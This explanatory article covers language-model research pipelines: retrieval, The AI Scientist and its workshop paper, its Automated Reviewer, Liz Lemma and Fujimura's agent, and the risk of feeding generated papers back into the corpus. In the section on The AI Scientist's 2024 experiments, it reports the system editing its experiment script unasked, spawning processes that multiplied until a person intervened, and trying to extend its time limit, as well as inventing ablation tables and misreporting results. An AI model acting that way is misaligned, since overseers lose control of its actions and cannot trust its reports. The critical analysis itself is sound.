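# Language-model pipelines that read papers, choose a conjecture and write a new paper, and what happens when their output is fed back

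## How a language model turns retrieved papers into a new one

A language-model research pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps in which a language model searches a store of papers, called the corpus, and proposes claims that the papers suggest. These claims are called conjectures until somebody tests them. The model then picks one and writes a new paper about it. Researchers have built such pipelines since 2024, mostly for machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments as well as write them up. If somebody adds the finished paper to the corpus, later runs can find it and build on it, which creates a feedback loop. Whether the loop accumulates knowledge or mistakes depends mostly on the steps between searching the corpus and adding the new paper.

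### Finding the passages

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. As Druck and Smith (2026) point out in *RAG Collapse*, this randomness is why the same prompt often yields different answers.

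A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training stops at some date, so the weights hold nothing from papers that appear afterwards. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model can still use those papers, because software finds documents relevant to a request and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its weights do not hold.

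Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) describe two phases of retrieval in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*. Before any query arrives, software cuts every document into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a query comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. The software compares that list with the stored ones and copies the few closest passages into the prompt, next to the query. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and, during training, retrieved five or ten of them per question. Cutting by length is quick, but Tang and colleagues note that it can end a passage mid-thought. In a scientific paper, that could separate a result from its caveat.

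The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and a passage p, each a list of n numbers,

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

where ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

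This example uses an invented research question, whether a spam filter makes fewer errors if it trains on short messages before long ones. The query's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The corpus holds three passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Sum of products | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
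| On the order of training examples | (6, 8) | 18 + 32 = 50 | 10 | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1.00 |
| On choosing messages for a spam filter | (12, 9) | 36 + 36 = 72 | 15 | 72 / (5 × 15) = 0.96 |
| On the price of servers | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 5 | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0.00 |

If the pipeline takes the top two passages, it leaves out the one on servers. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the sum of products without dividing by the lengths, which would put the passage on choosing messages first here.

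All this takes little computation because the software computes each embedding only once. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a model that had to read both sentences of every pair together, and about five seconds with one that gave each sentence its own embedding.

The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true, who wrote it or whether its experiment took place, so a paper with an invented result about training order can score just as high as a real one. The search can also miss relevant information, and the model can only sometimes make up for that. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions whose answers were in none of the retrieved documents, so it must have drawn on its weights. Kim and colleagues' claim that a model cannot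 make up for information the search failed to return is therefore a little too strong as a general rule, but it holds for a finding published last month, which the weights would not contain.

### From a question to a paper

Tang and colleagues distinguish a pipeline, in which the designer fixes the order of the steps, from an agent, in which the model chooses at run time what to do next. Many research systems combine the two. In the system that Fujimura (2026) describes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an instruction document sets out the stages, and a general-purpose coding agent decides how to carry out each one.

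Back to the spam filter. The pipeline searches its corpus and gets five passages. Suppose that two report gains from training small models on easy examples first, one found no such gain with a large training set, and two are about spam filters in general. The pipeline puts all five in the prompt and asks for several conjectures. The model might propose that

- training on short messages first lowers the error rate;
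- it does so only when the training set is small;
- training on long messages first works better when many of the labels are wrong.

Asked again, it would probably propose a somewhat different list.

The same model, or another, then scores each conjecture from 1 to 5 on, say, novelty, importance and feasibility. Suppose the plain claim about short messages gets 2, 3 and 5, the claim about small training sets gets 4, 3 and 5, and the claim about wrong labels gets 5, 4 and 2. The totals are 10, 12 and 11, so the pipeline selects the claim about small training sets. Without feasibility, the totals are 5, 7 and 9, and it selects the claim about wrong labels. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore strongly influences what gets studied, even if no human sees the list. The scores are also only opinions about untested ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues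 (2026), describes a pair of studies in which expert reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but high novelty ratings did not hold up once people carried the ideas out.

If the pipeline has a test stage, it now writes code to test the conjecture, trains the filter in both orders on a small and a large set of messages, and repeats each run a few times with different random starts. If the error rate on the small set is 4.1% with short messages first and 4.3% with random order, but repeated runs differ from each other by about 0.4 points, there is no clear difference between the two orders. A pipeline without a test stage goes straight to writing the paper, and its only evidence is the five passages.

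The model then writes the paper from the passages and whatever results exist. With these numbers, a paper that concludes "short-first training reduces spam errors" makes an overclaim, a conclusion stronger than its evidence supports. If the code had crashed and the paper reported 4.1% anyway, that would be a fabrication. The paper then goes through review, often by a model reviewer, a language model that scores papers as a peer reviewer would, and then revision. Even a careful reviewer with only the text could pass the fabricated version, since the text is consistent. Fujimura's reviewer also gets the records and reruns the study from them, so it could at least discover that the result is missing.

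Last, somebody or something stores the paper.

Real systems group these stages differently. Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and Moor (2025) build on in *AgentRxiv*, has three phases: literature review, experimentation and report writing. It uses scores from a language model to guide both the code and the paper, long before a finished paper reaches a reviewer.

### What returns to the corpus

In a design with no feedback, the new paper is not added to the corpus, so the next run searches the same papers as before. Schmidgall and Moor describe earlier systems as working in isolation in this way, including The AI Scientist, an early end-to-end system for machine-learning research. Fujimura's runs were also separate. The agent was instructed not to read the directories of earlier runs, though no access control prevented it from doing so.

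A pipeline can also add every paper it writes to the corpus it retrieves from. On AgentRxiv, a preprint server for papers by language-model agents, a paper becomes searchable as soon as an agent uploads it. With this design, the spam paper joins the corpus whether or not its conclusion is fair. The next run on a related question may well retrieve it, and one of the five passages in the prompt then comes from a paper the same model wrote.

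The remaining design returns only output that has passed a check. Ding and colleagues point to two examples. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs, and an evaluator runs and scores each one before accepting it. In theorem proving with Lean, a formal language, software mechanically accepts or rejects each proof. These systems produce programs and proofs rather than papers, which is much of why such a strict check is possible. The closest equivalent for the spam paper would be a check that reruns the code and compares the numbers, which would confirm the 4.1% and 4.3% figures but miss the overclaim.

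Passing a check means little unless we know which check it was. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the possible signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that the improvement systems have demonstrated follows that ranking.

A pipeline designed without feedback can still take in its own output unintentionally. If it searches the open web or a public preprint server, it can retrieve one of its own earlier papers that somebody has posted there.

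A language model's writing can influence what it writes later through retraining on its own text or through feedback through the corpus. Retraining changes the weights, so every later answer, on any subject, comes from an altered model, and removing the influence of one bad paper generally takes more training. Feedback through the corpus leaves the weights unchanged and changes only what goes into the prompt. If a bad paper is deleted from the index, no later run will retrieve it, though its influence remains in papers that already relied on it. *SplatLab* (2026), a paper on automated graphics research, mentions an example of each in passing. CycleResearcher trains a language model further on a cycle of research, review and refinement, while AgentRxiv shares a pool of preprints across runs.

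The corpus route is reversible, but it is not necessarily milder than the training route, because a single document carries far more weight in it. If a prompt contains five retrieved passages, each is a fifth of the evidence, whereas one paper hardly counts among the millions of documents in a training set. For much the same reason, Druck and Smith expect a model's answers to narrow faster when it retrieves its own text than when it trains on that text. They call the first effect RAG collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described the second, model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

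### Four questions for every case

Recent surveys use different criteria to grade how far such loops close. Chen and colleagues grade by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with a person auditing the outcomes, or no person at all. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades by the outermost loop that an agent can reliably close without mandatory human intervention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, with closed loops inside a predefined question at level 3. Ding and colleagues placed nine of 24 systems at their closed-loop level, but an outside measurement determined the next step in only one of the nine, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents. These labels are rough, since a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on the autonomy level of only half of a ten-system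 sample.

The grades also give little information about whether a system's papers enter the corpus that later searches draw on. Ding and colleagues grade The AI Scientist as closed-loop, while Schmidgall and Moor class it as isolated. They can both be right, because a system can use its results to choose its next step even if no later search finds its finished papers. Four simpler questions distinguish the cases better.

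A pipeline may retrieve only a small part of its corpus, however large it is. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the corpus has 100 passages but the queries keep returning the same three, so 97% of it goes unused.

Fujimura divides selection into setting the research area, choosing the specific question, and deciding which finished outputs to show anyone. A system can automate the choice of question and leave the other two to people. Even the ideas that start the process still come largely from human insight, task descriptions written in advance, or a person who picks among hypotheses, according to *AgentIdeaBench* (2026).

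Pipelines vary widely in how they test their claims. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists the tests used for different systems: model reviewers, workshop reviewers, human judgments of novelty, checks that the numbers agree with each other, and Lean proofs for some claims. One of these systems, in computational physics, ran for six days without scientific input from a human, searched about 11,000 papers and produced a manuscript with three candidate findings. Its checks could establish that the numbers were consistent, but not that the findings were true.

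A pipeline may return all of its papers to the corpus, none of them, or only those that pass a check, but information can also carry over in other ways. While developing his system, Fujimura revised the instruction document between 13 runs, drawing on assessments of the previous runs. The agent was not supposed to receive any earlier paper, but it still received lessons from the earlier runs through the revised instructions.

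## The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

The AI Scientist is the standard example of a pipeline that goes from an idea to a finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Version 1, introduced in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), modified a small working program, called a template, that a person had to write for each research area. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) dropped the template in *The AI Scientist-v2* and submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described both versions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. The preprint, which has the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), gives the prompts and settings in a long supplement.

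### The archive of ideas

Both versions start by filling an archive of ideas in a field the user chooses. In version 1, the model writes a title and an experimental plan for each idea and rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The pipeline then gives the model the list of ideas so far and prompts it for another. The design comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a varied collection of candidates and makes new ones by altering old ones.

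In the 2024 description, the system adds each completed idea and its review to this archive, so the scores of finished papers can influence what the model proposes next. In the actual experiments, though, Lu and colleagues had the system generate ideas without waiting for reviews, so that it could work on many at once. They saw no drop in the average review score. Perhaps the scores were of little use to the model in choosing ideas.

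Version 2 also shows the model its earlier proposals, but the proposal format has no field for scores, and the prompts for generating ideas have no slot for previous results. The model is also asked for something that differs from the list, so earlier ideas inform later ones mostly as things to avoid. This avoidance works only within a run, since in 2024 the system often produced very similar ideas in different runs, even with different models. One remedy Lu and colleagues suggested was to let the system follow up on its own best ideas.

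Having the system build on its own earlier papers was still a plan in 2026. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's designers, said that with additional research "each new discovery could build on the system's own prior discoveries". In the published experiments, the system used results to guide its next step within a run, but didn't use finished papers to guide later ones.

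### Searching for earlier work

In the spam-filter example, the pipeline retrieved papers first and got its conjectures from them. In version 1 of The AI Scientist, the model first proposes an idea, drawing on the template, the list of earlier ideas and what it learned in training, and then searches the literature to see whether somebody has already done it.

The search uses Semantic Scholar, a public index of research papers. In each of up to ten rounds, the model writes a query and receives the top ten results with their abstracts. Its prompt includes instructions to be a harsh critic and to call the idea novel if it has searched enough and found no paper that overlaps significantly. The *Nature* article describes the system as discarding ideas with "high semantic similarity" to existing work, but according to the prompt, the model judges this similarity itself rather than computing a measure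 such as the cosine.

A rule of this kind can't distinguish a new idea from a bad search, since the model finds no overlapping paper in either case. The prompt also advises the model that a query works best if it can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. This advice is little help in finding papers the model has never seen, which are the ones it most needs to find.

The pass rates from 2024 are high. On a template for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, Claude Sonnet 3.5 approved 49 of its own 51 ideas and Llama 3.1 405B approved 31 of its 51. On a template about grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data, GPT-4o approved all 51 of its own. Lu and colleagues point out that these rates can't be used to rank the models' originality, because each model judged its own ideas.

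Version 2 moves the search into the idea stage. The model should search at least once before it settles on a proposal, and it revises the proposal based on the results. It can therefore use the papers it finds to shape a conjecture as well as to reject one, but the model that proposes the idea still decides whether it is new.

### Experiments from a template

A template consists of a program that trains a small baseline model in minutes and a script that draws the plots. Version 1 passes the idea to Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model. Aider plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. It can make up to four further attempts after an error, and each experiment has a two-hour limit. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in a journal and uses them to plan the next one.

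Many ideas fail at this stage. On the diffusion template, Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 38 of its 49 approved ideas through the experiments, and GPT-4o got 17 of 41 through. Code that runs can also test the wrong thing. On the language-modelling template, a few ideas lowered the error by leaking information about the tokens the model was supposed to predict. Lu and colleagues advised checking the implementation by hand before trusting a result.

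In some of the 2024 runs, the system also made changes nobody had asked for to the script that ran its experiments. In one run, the new code relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, the new code saved a copy of the trained model at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

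The attempt to extend the time limit resembles reward hacking, since a longer limit can turn a failed run into a completed one without improving the science. But editing that script was the system's job, and version 1 had very little isolation from the computer it ran on. The incidents are better evidence that barriers were missing than that the system intended to bypass them. Lu and colleagues recommended containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. According to the supplement by Yamada and colleagues, the template-free version has a separate driver program that monitors the time limits, and the generated code can read and write files only in its own working directory.

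### Experiments by tree search

Without a template, the system writes its first program from scratch, and that program may be a poor start. Version 2 therefore keeps many attempts and returns to the promising ones. Each attempt is a node in a tree and holds its plan, code, results, plots and any feedback. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, finds a plot unlabelled or misleading.

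The system then expands several nodes at once. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it tries to improve the most promising working node, which a language model selects based on the performance figures, the course of training and the plots.

The search has four stages: building a first working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component to see whether it matters. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best node, and the next stage starts from that node. In the 2025 configuration, the stages were limited to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes, each node could run for at most an hour, and a paper took between several hours and 15 hours.

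In one run described in the *Nature* article, the system tested whether slowing the learning of the features that a network learns fastest would stop it relying on shortcuts. The system first built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue. In later nodes it tuned the strength of the method, fixed a crash, added a dataset of celebrity faces and one of waterbirds, and balanced the groups in the training and test data. It finished with ablations of the warm-up period and the penalty. Version 1, which ran five experiments in a fixed order, could hardly have completed all these steps.

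A search that keeps the best of many attempts will tend to keep some that were merely lucky. Version 2 partly guards against this by repeating the chosen experiments with different random seeds and reporting the mean and the spread. Repeating them doesn't correct a badly chosen measure of success, and according to the supplement, the model defines the measures itself right after it settles on the idea.

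### The write-up

Version 1 fills in a blank conference template section by section, using the journal and the plots. It writes the related-work section last. For this section, it runs up to 20 more rounds of search on Semantic Scholar, compares the results with the nearly finished draft, and writes a short note on where and why to cite each paper it picks. Software copies the bibliographic entry directly, so the reference itself should exist, but the sentence around it can still misdescribe the cited paper. The system therefore finds most of the literature after the experiments are over, too late to change them.

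Lu and colleagues examined one of the 2024 papers, on a two-branch diffusion model, in detail. Its main results matched the logs exactly, including a 12.8% fall in error on one dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. On another dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper reported this as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong type of graphics processor, though the system had no way of knowing which type it had used.

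Instructions to the model can cause fabrication as well as prevent it. An early writing prompt called for confidence intervals and ablations in every paper. When the system had not run any ablations, it sometimes invented a whole table of them. Lu and colleagues say they fixed this by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed.

Version 2 writes the paper in a single pass and then revises it. A vision-language model compares each figure with its caption and the passage that refers to it.

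### The Automated Reviewer

The last stage is a model reviewer that follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2026 version runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five independent reviews of a paper, each with numerical scores, including an overall score from 1 to 10, and a list of strengths and weaknesses. Another language-model call, acting as area chair, then combines the reviews into one decision.

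Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers that people had submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where the real decisions are public. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because most submissions fail. On the papers from 2017 to 2024, a reviewer that rejected everything would be right 65% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

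balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that it accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects)

A reviewer that rejects everything judges 0% of accepted papers and 100% of rejected papers correctly, which averages to 50%, the same as flipping a coin. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on the 2017–2024 papers. Because o4-mini's training data may have included those decisions, the team also tested the reviewer on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. It scored 66%, a drop within the margins of error.

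| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting everything | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The human figures come from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The human committees and the Automated Reviewer reach the same balanced accuracy but make nearly opposite mistakes. The humans turned down about half of the papers that another committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that humans rejected. These error rates don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the reviewer replicates the collective judgement of humans "with high fidelity". The comparison is also loose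 because the two groups of papers came from different conferences, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

This leniency matters if the reviewer is used as a filter. In a set of 100 papers like those from 2017 to 2024, human reviewers would have accepted 35 and rejected 65. The Automated Reviewer would accept 83% of the 35 (29 papers) and 45% of the 65 (another 29), so half of the papers it approved would be ones that people rejected. The article also reports a higher F1 score for the reviewer (0.62) than for humans (0.49), but F1 ignores correct rejections and so favours a lenient reviewer. Accepting all 100 papers would score about 0.52.

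Lu and colleagues then used the reviewer to score the system's own papers. Among models released from 2023 to mid-2025, newer ones produced papers with higher scores, and release date accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose with the number of nodes in the tree search. With recent models, the average paper came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

These trends are plausible, but they are trends in the reviewer's scores. A newer model may do a better study or just write a more polished paper about an equally weak one, and a reviewer that reads only the paper would have trouble telling which. The test on ICLR papers doesn't show that the reviewer can tell the difference, because people wrote those papers and had usually run the experiments they reported.

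### The ICLR workshop test

The team submitted papers for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which invites papers on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board approved the test. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of which came from The AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated.

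One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. The team then withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for such work. The workshop therefore never accepted the paper, though the organisers said it would very likely have got in.

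The paper tests whether a network generalises better to new combinations of familiar parts if training penalises large changes between the embeddings of successive inputs. On invented arithmetic expressions, the penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt. The original proposal also included machine translation and other standard tests, but the finished paper has only the arithmetic.

Yamada and colleagues checked the code and found problems that aren't apparent from the text. About 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training data. This is serious for a paper on generalisation, because a network can answer from memory if an expression was in its training data, and a null result on such a test is weak evidence that the penalty doesn't work. They also warned that the unclear description might lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its internal memory),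 when it applied to the input embeddings. The reviewer who gave the 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden states. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, reported low confidence in their assessment.

The test measured whether the system could write a paper that persuades workshop reviewers, and the overlap shows that persuading them is far from producing a reliable result. This doesn't make the reviewers careless, because they had a four-page paper to judge and workshops exist for preliminary work.

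The workshop was also less selective than the main ICLR conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, we would expect about two acceptances, and there would be about a 22% chance of one or none. The papers therefore did somewhat worse than typical workshop submissions, though three papers are too few to conclude much from.

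And people chose those three. The 2025 report describes how it went:

- The system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and then about 20 more after the team changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications.
- The team picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, for their fit with the workshop and their potential interest.
- The system ran the whole pipeline several times on each idea, with different random starts.
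- The team read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

According to the *Nature* article, the team also checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

Lu and colleagues argue that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, only among others and at a greater total cost. They are right, and this answers the suspicion that people did the research, but it doesn't show how good a typical paper from the system is. If one manuscript in 20 were good enough for the workshop (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of three random submissions got in would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If an expert read 30 manuscripts and could spot the good ones, the chance would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The pipeline is equally good in both cases, and the expert's selection accounts for the difference. Yamada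 and colleagues say openly that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does. The one in three is therefore a success rate for the system and its human selectors together.

Sakana AI calls the result the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". The claim to be first also appears in the preprint, but the *Nature* article presents the result only as an example. For a pipeline that stores its own papers, the selection matters more than who was first, because the pipeline would also store the unselected papers unless something else did the choosing. The Automated Reviewer could do this, but it accepts about half of the human-written papers that human reviewers reject.

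### An independent test of version 1

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) examined everything the system produced. They tested version 1 with GPT-4o, using a template they wrote for a recommender system (software that suggests items such as films), and asked for ways to reduce the recommender's energy use. They supplied two starting ideas, and the AI Scientist generated ten more.

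The novelty check approved all 12, including micro-batching, a long-established training technique. It also approved one of the two starting ideas, e-fold cross-validation, a method Beel's own group had already published for testing a model with less computation. The resulting paper cited none of the existing papers on e-fold cross-validation, though Semantic Scholar listed them under that name. The manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references across all manuscripts dated from 2020 or later.

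Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors, a failure rate no worse than GPT-4o's in tests by Sakana's own team. Some that ran were wrong. In the e-fold experiment, the system's plan was to compare four values of a setting, but it left the setting at 2 throughout. It also never reran the standard method, so the new one appeared better than it could possibly be. Elsewhere, the system claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

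The seven completed experiments produced seven manuscripts. Four contained incorrect or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Each manuscript cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compare the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate with a deadline.

The system's own reviewer rightly rejected all seven papers, but it cited lesser faults, such as the single small dataset, and overlooked the flawed results and missing sections. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. The reviewer in the 2026 table was more lenient, but it used a different model. Lu and colleagues had themselves found in 2024 that the reviewer rejected about three-quarters of accepted papers when it used GPT-4o and an unadjusted threshold.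 The reviewer's strictness therefore depends heavily on its model and threshold.

This evaluation covers only one template, one dataset and one model, GPT-4o, which Sakana's team had found wrote worse papers than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The novelty check had also rejected some ideas in earlier trials. Seven manuscripts are too few to give a precise error rate, but they show that wrong numbers were common in at least one ordinary use of the system, which a test on three chosen papers could not have revealed.

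Version 2 answers some of the criticism. It needs no template, searches the literature while it forms the idea, looks at its own figures, and repeats experiments to report the spread of results, which Beel and colleagues had found missing from all the manuscripts. The tree search also gives it many more chances to repair broken code. The criticism of its reliability is harder to dismiss, because the *Nature* article still lists incorrect implementations, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations among the common failures, and doesn't report how often an unselected paper contains a wrong or invented number.

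## How conjectures are generated and chosen in Liz Lemma and Autonomous Research Agents

The AI Scientist starts from a field that the user names and proposes ideas that differ from those already in its archive. Liz Lemma starts from a few papers that a person supplies, writes up several conjectures and leaves readers to sort them afterwards. In Fujimura's Autonomous Research Agents (October 2026), the agent starts from recent technologies, writes at least a dozen questions, scores them and studies one.

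### Theory papers in half an hour

Liz Lemma is an automated research assistant that writes theory papers in response to existing papers. The forum post *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively* describes how its author used it. He had been thinking about chatbots that carry advertising, and he found one paper on auctioning sponsored questions and another on incomplete contracts. He gave both to Liz Lemma with a topic, the principal–agent problem (how to get somebody who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own), and about 30 minutes later he had four new papers. He then supplied one to three papers at a time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and got three new papers for each set.

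"Liz Lemma and Autonomous Research Agents" describes the process as a search through plausible papers close to the sources. It offers two guesses about where the ideas come from but tests neither. The model may be filling in what has changed since the source paper came out, or it may be matching concepts from its training data to the source's narrower subject. The process has no experiments, so it resembles the spam-filter pipeline without a test stage.

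The paper he looks at most closely is about a chatbot that searches the web for a user. It can send a more informative query, q↓, or a less informative one that brings in more revenue, q↑. Write V for a query's value to the user, B for its revenue, and w for how much the system cares about revenue. Suppose the system picks whichever query has the higher V + wB. It then picks the lucrative query whenever

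V(q↑) + wB(q↑) ≥ V(q↓) + wB(q↓), which rearranges to V(q↓) − V(q↑) ≤ w × (B(q↑) − B(q↓))

The left side is the user's loss, ΔV, and the bracket on the right is the extra revenue, ΔB, so the condition becomes ΔV ≤ wΔB. This is the paper's core formula, the "Steering Threshold". If the user loses 2 units of value and the company gains 3 units of revenue, the system steers the user when w is at least 2/3.

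The derivation only moves two terms across an inequality sign. The system sacrifices the user's interest when the revenue outweighs the loss, which is already what it means to maximise V + wB, so the formula is correct by definition. To learn about real chatbots, someone would have to measure w in one, or show that chatbots trade value for revenue this way at all. A chatbot with a fixed limit on how much value the user may lose would not follow the formula.

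A reviewer looking for false statements could easily pass a paper like this, because its central statement is true. Fabrication is less of a worry in pure theory than in an experimental paper, and emptiness is more of one. (One of the other titles does promise "2026-Scale Evidence", which is odd for a process with no experiments.)

The titles are also repetitive. The post lists 22 papers written in response to quite different sources, yet ten of the titles contain some form of "audit" or the word "overlap". Several others use terms from economics, such as shadow prices, public goods and the price of anarchy.

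The author acknowledges that some of the papers' assumptions don't hold up, some ideas don't carry over and some conclusions don't follow. He argues that each paper still has a positive expected value because it may contribute to work that nobody would otherwise do.

That may be true even before we count the reader's time. Suppose one paper in 20 saves a researcher ten hours (both figures are invented). Each paper then saves half an hour on average, and anyone who needs longer than that to judge a paper loses time overall. A flawed paper can also have negative value if a pipeline stores it where later searches will find it.

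The author thinks sorting the papers is the hard part. He suggests that voters pick winners, an annotator comments on them, and a committee approves the revised versions. He leaves open whether people or models would fill these roles, though he thinks people probably still need to be involved somewhere. Choosing a conjecture after the paper is written makes some sense when writing takes so little effort, but the voters then have to judge the conjecture without being swayed by a finished paper with formulas in it.

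### From technologies to questions

The research agent in Fujimura's system runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. It first writes down the three questions it produces most readily and marks them as obvious, which caps their later non-obviousness score at 2 out of 5.

It then draws on several areas of computer science to list six or more technologies that did not exist before about 2024. For each one, it describes what the technology can do without naming it, then looks outside computer science for someone who could not make some judgement until now because that ability did not exist. It writes at least twelve questions from these situations, with no more than a third coming from any one technology or field.

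Each question then goes through six checks:

- Does the study need the new capability, or is the technology decoration?
- Has anybody already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
- Does the main result follow from definitions or from how the data came about?
- Can the agent compare any judgements by AI with public facts?
- Can it actually use the technology, or the technology's published outputs, in this run?
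- Which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer?

The third check would have caught the steering threshold. Fujimura included it because reviews of his earlier runs most often began with that fault.

The agent next searches for earlier work on its top five questions and tries out the top three on a small scale. It scores every question from 1 to 5 on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification. The total of the first five scores decides which question it chooses. If feasibility is 2 or less, the agent must narrow the question and score it again.

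Before the final choice, a different OpenAI model, gpt-6-astra, criticises the top five candidates. It receives the questions, method outlines and closest earlier work, but not the agent's scores or favourite. The agent decides which criticisms to accept.

All the checks and scores are the agent's own judgements, and nothing enforces them. In one run, the agent chose a question about weather forecasts even though it had noted in its record that the mathematical question could have been studied before 2024.

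### How the instructions moved the topics

Fujimura reached this procedure by revising the instructions over 13 development runs, and classified the questions the agent came up with in each. Opus 5.5 in the table is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the other models are OpenAI's.

| Run | Model | Research area in the instructions | Questions | Commonest subjects | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
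| 1 | gpt-6-sol | None | 2 | Mathematics (2) | A form of the birthday problem |
| 2 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science | 2 | Computer systems (2) | Caches |
| 3 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; should change someone's judgement | 10 | Computer systems (3), society (3) | Tracking on local-government websites |
| 4 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; problems of the AI era welcome | 16 | AI and its tools (9) | Edit tools of coding agents |
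| 5 | GPT-6 | Unchanged | 11 | AI and its tools (8) | Engines for structured output |
| 6 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future research agents | 19 | AI behaviour and research practice (16) | Whether agents check welcome results less |
| 7 | Opus 5.5 | Unchanged | 18 | AI behaviour and research practice (15) | Checks on reported benchmark values |
| 8 | gpt-6.1-sol | Unchanged | 15 | Computer systems (6), mathematics (5) | Reuse of learning-curve archives |
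| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science; readers are people in the field | 15 | Computer systems (11) | Document retrieval |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Unchanged | 15 | Computer systems (9) | Workflow caches |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | Any field; hint at societal problems | 15 | Society (14) | Chemicals in drinking water |
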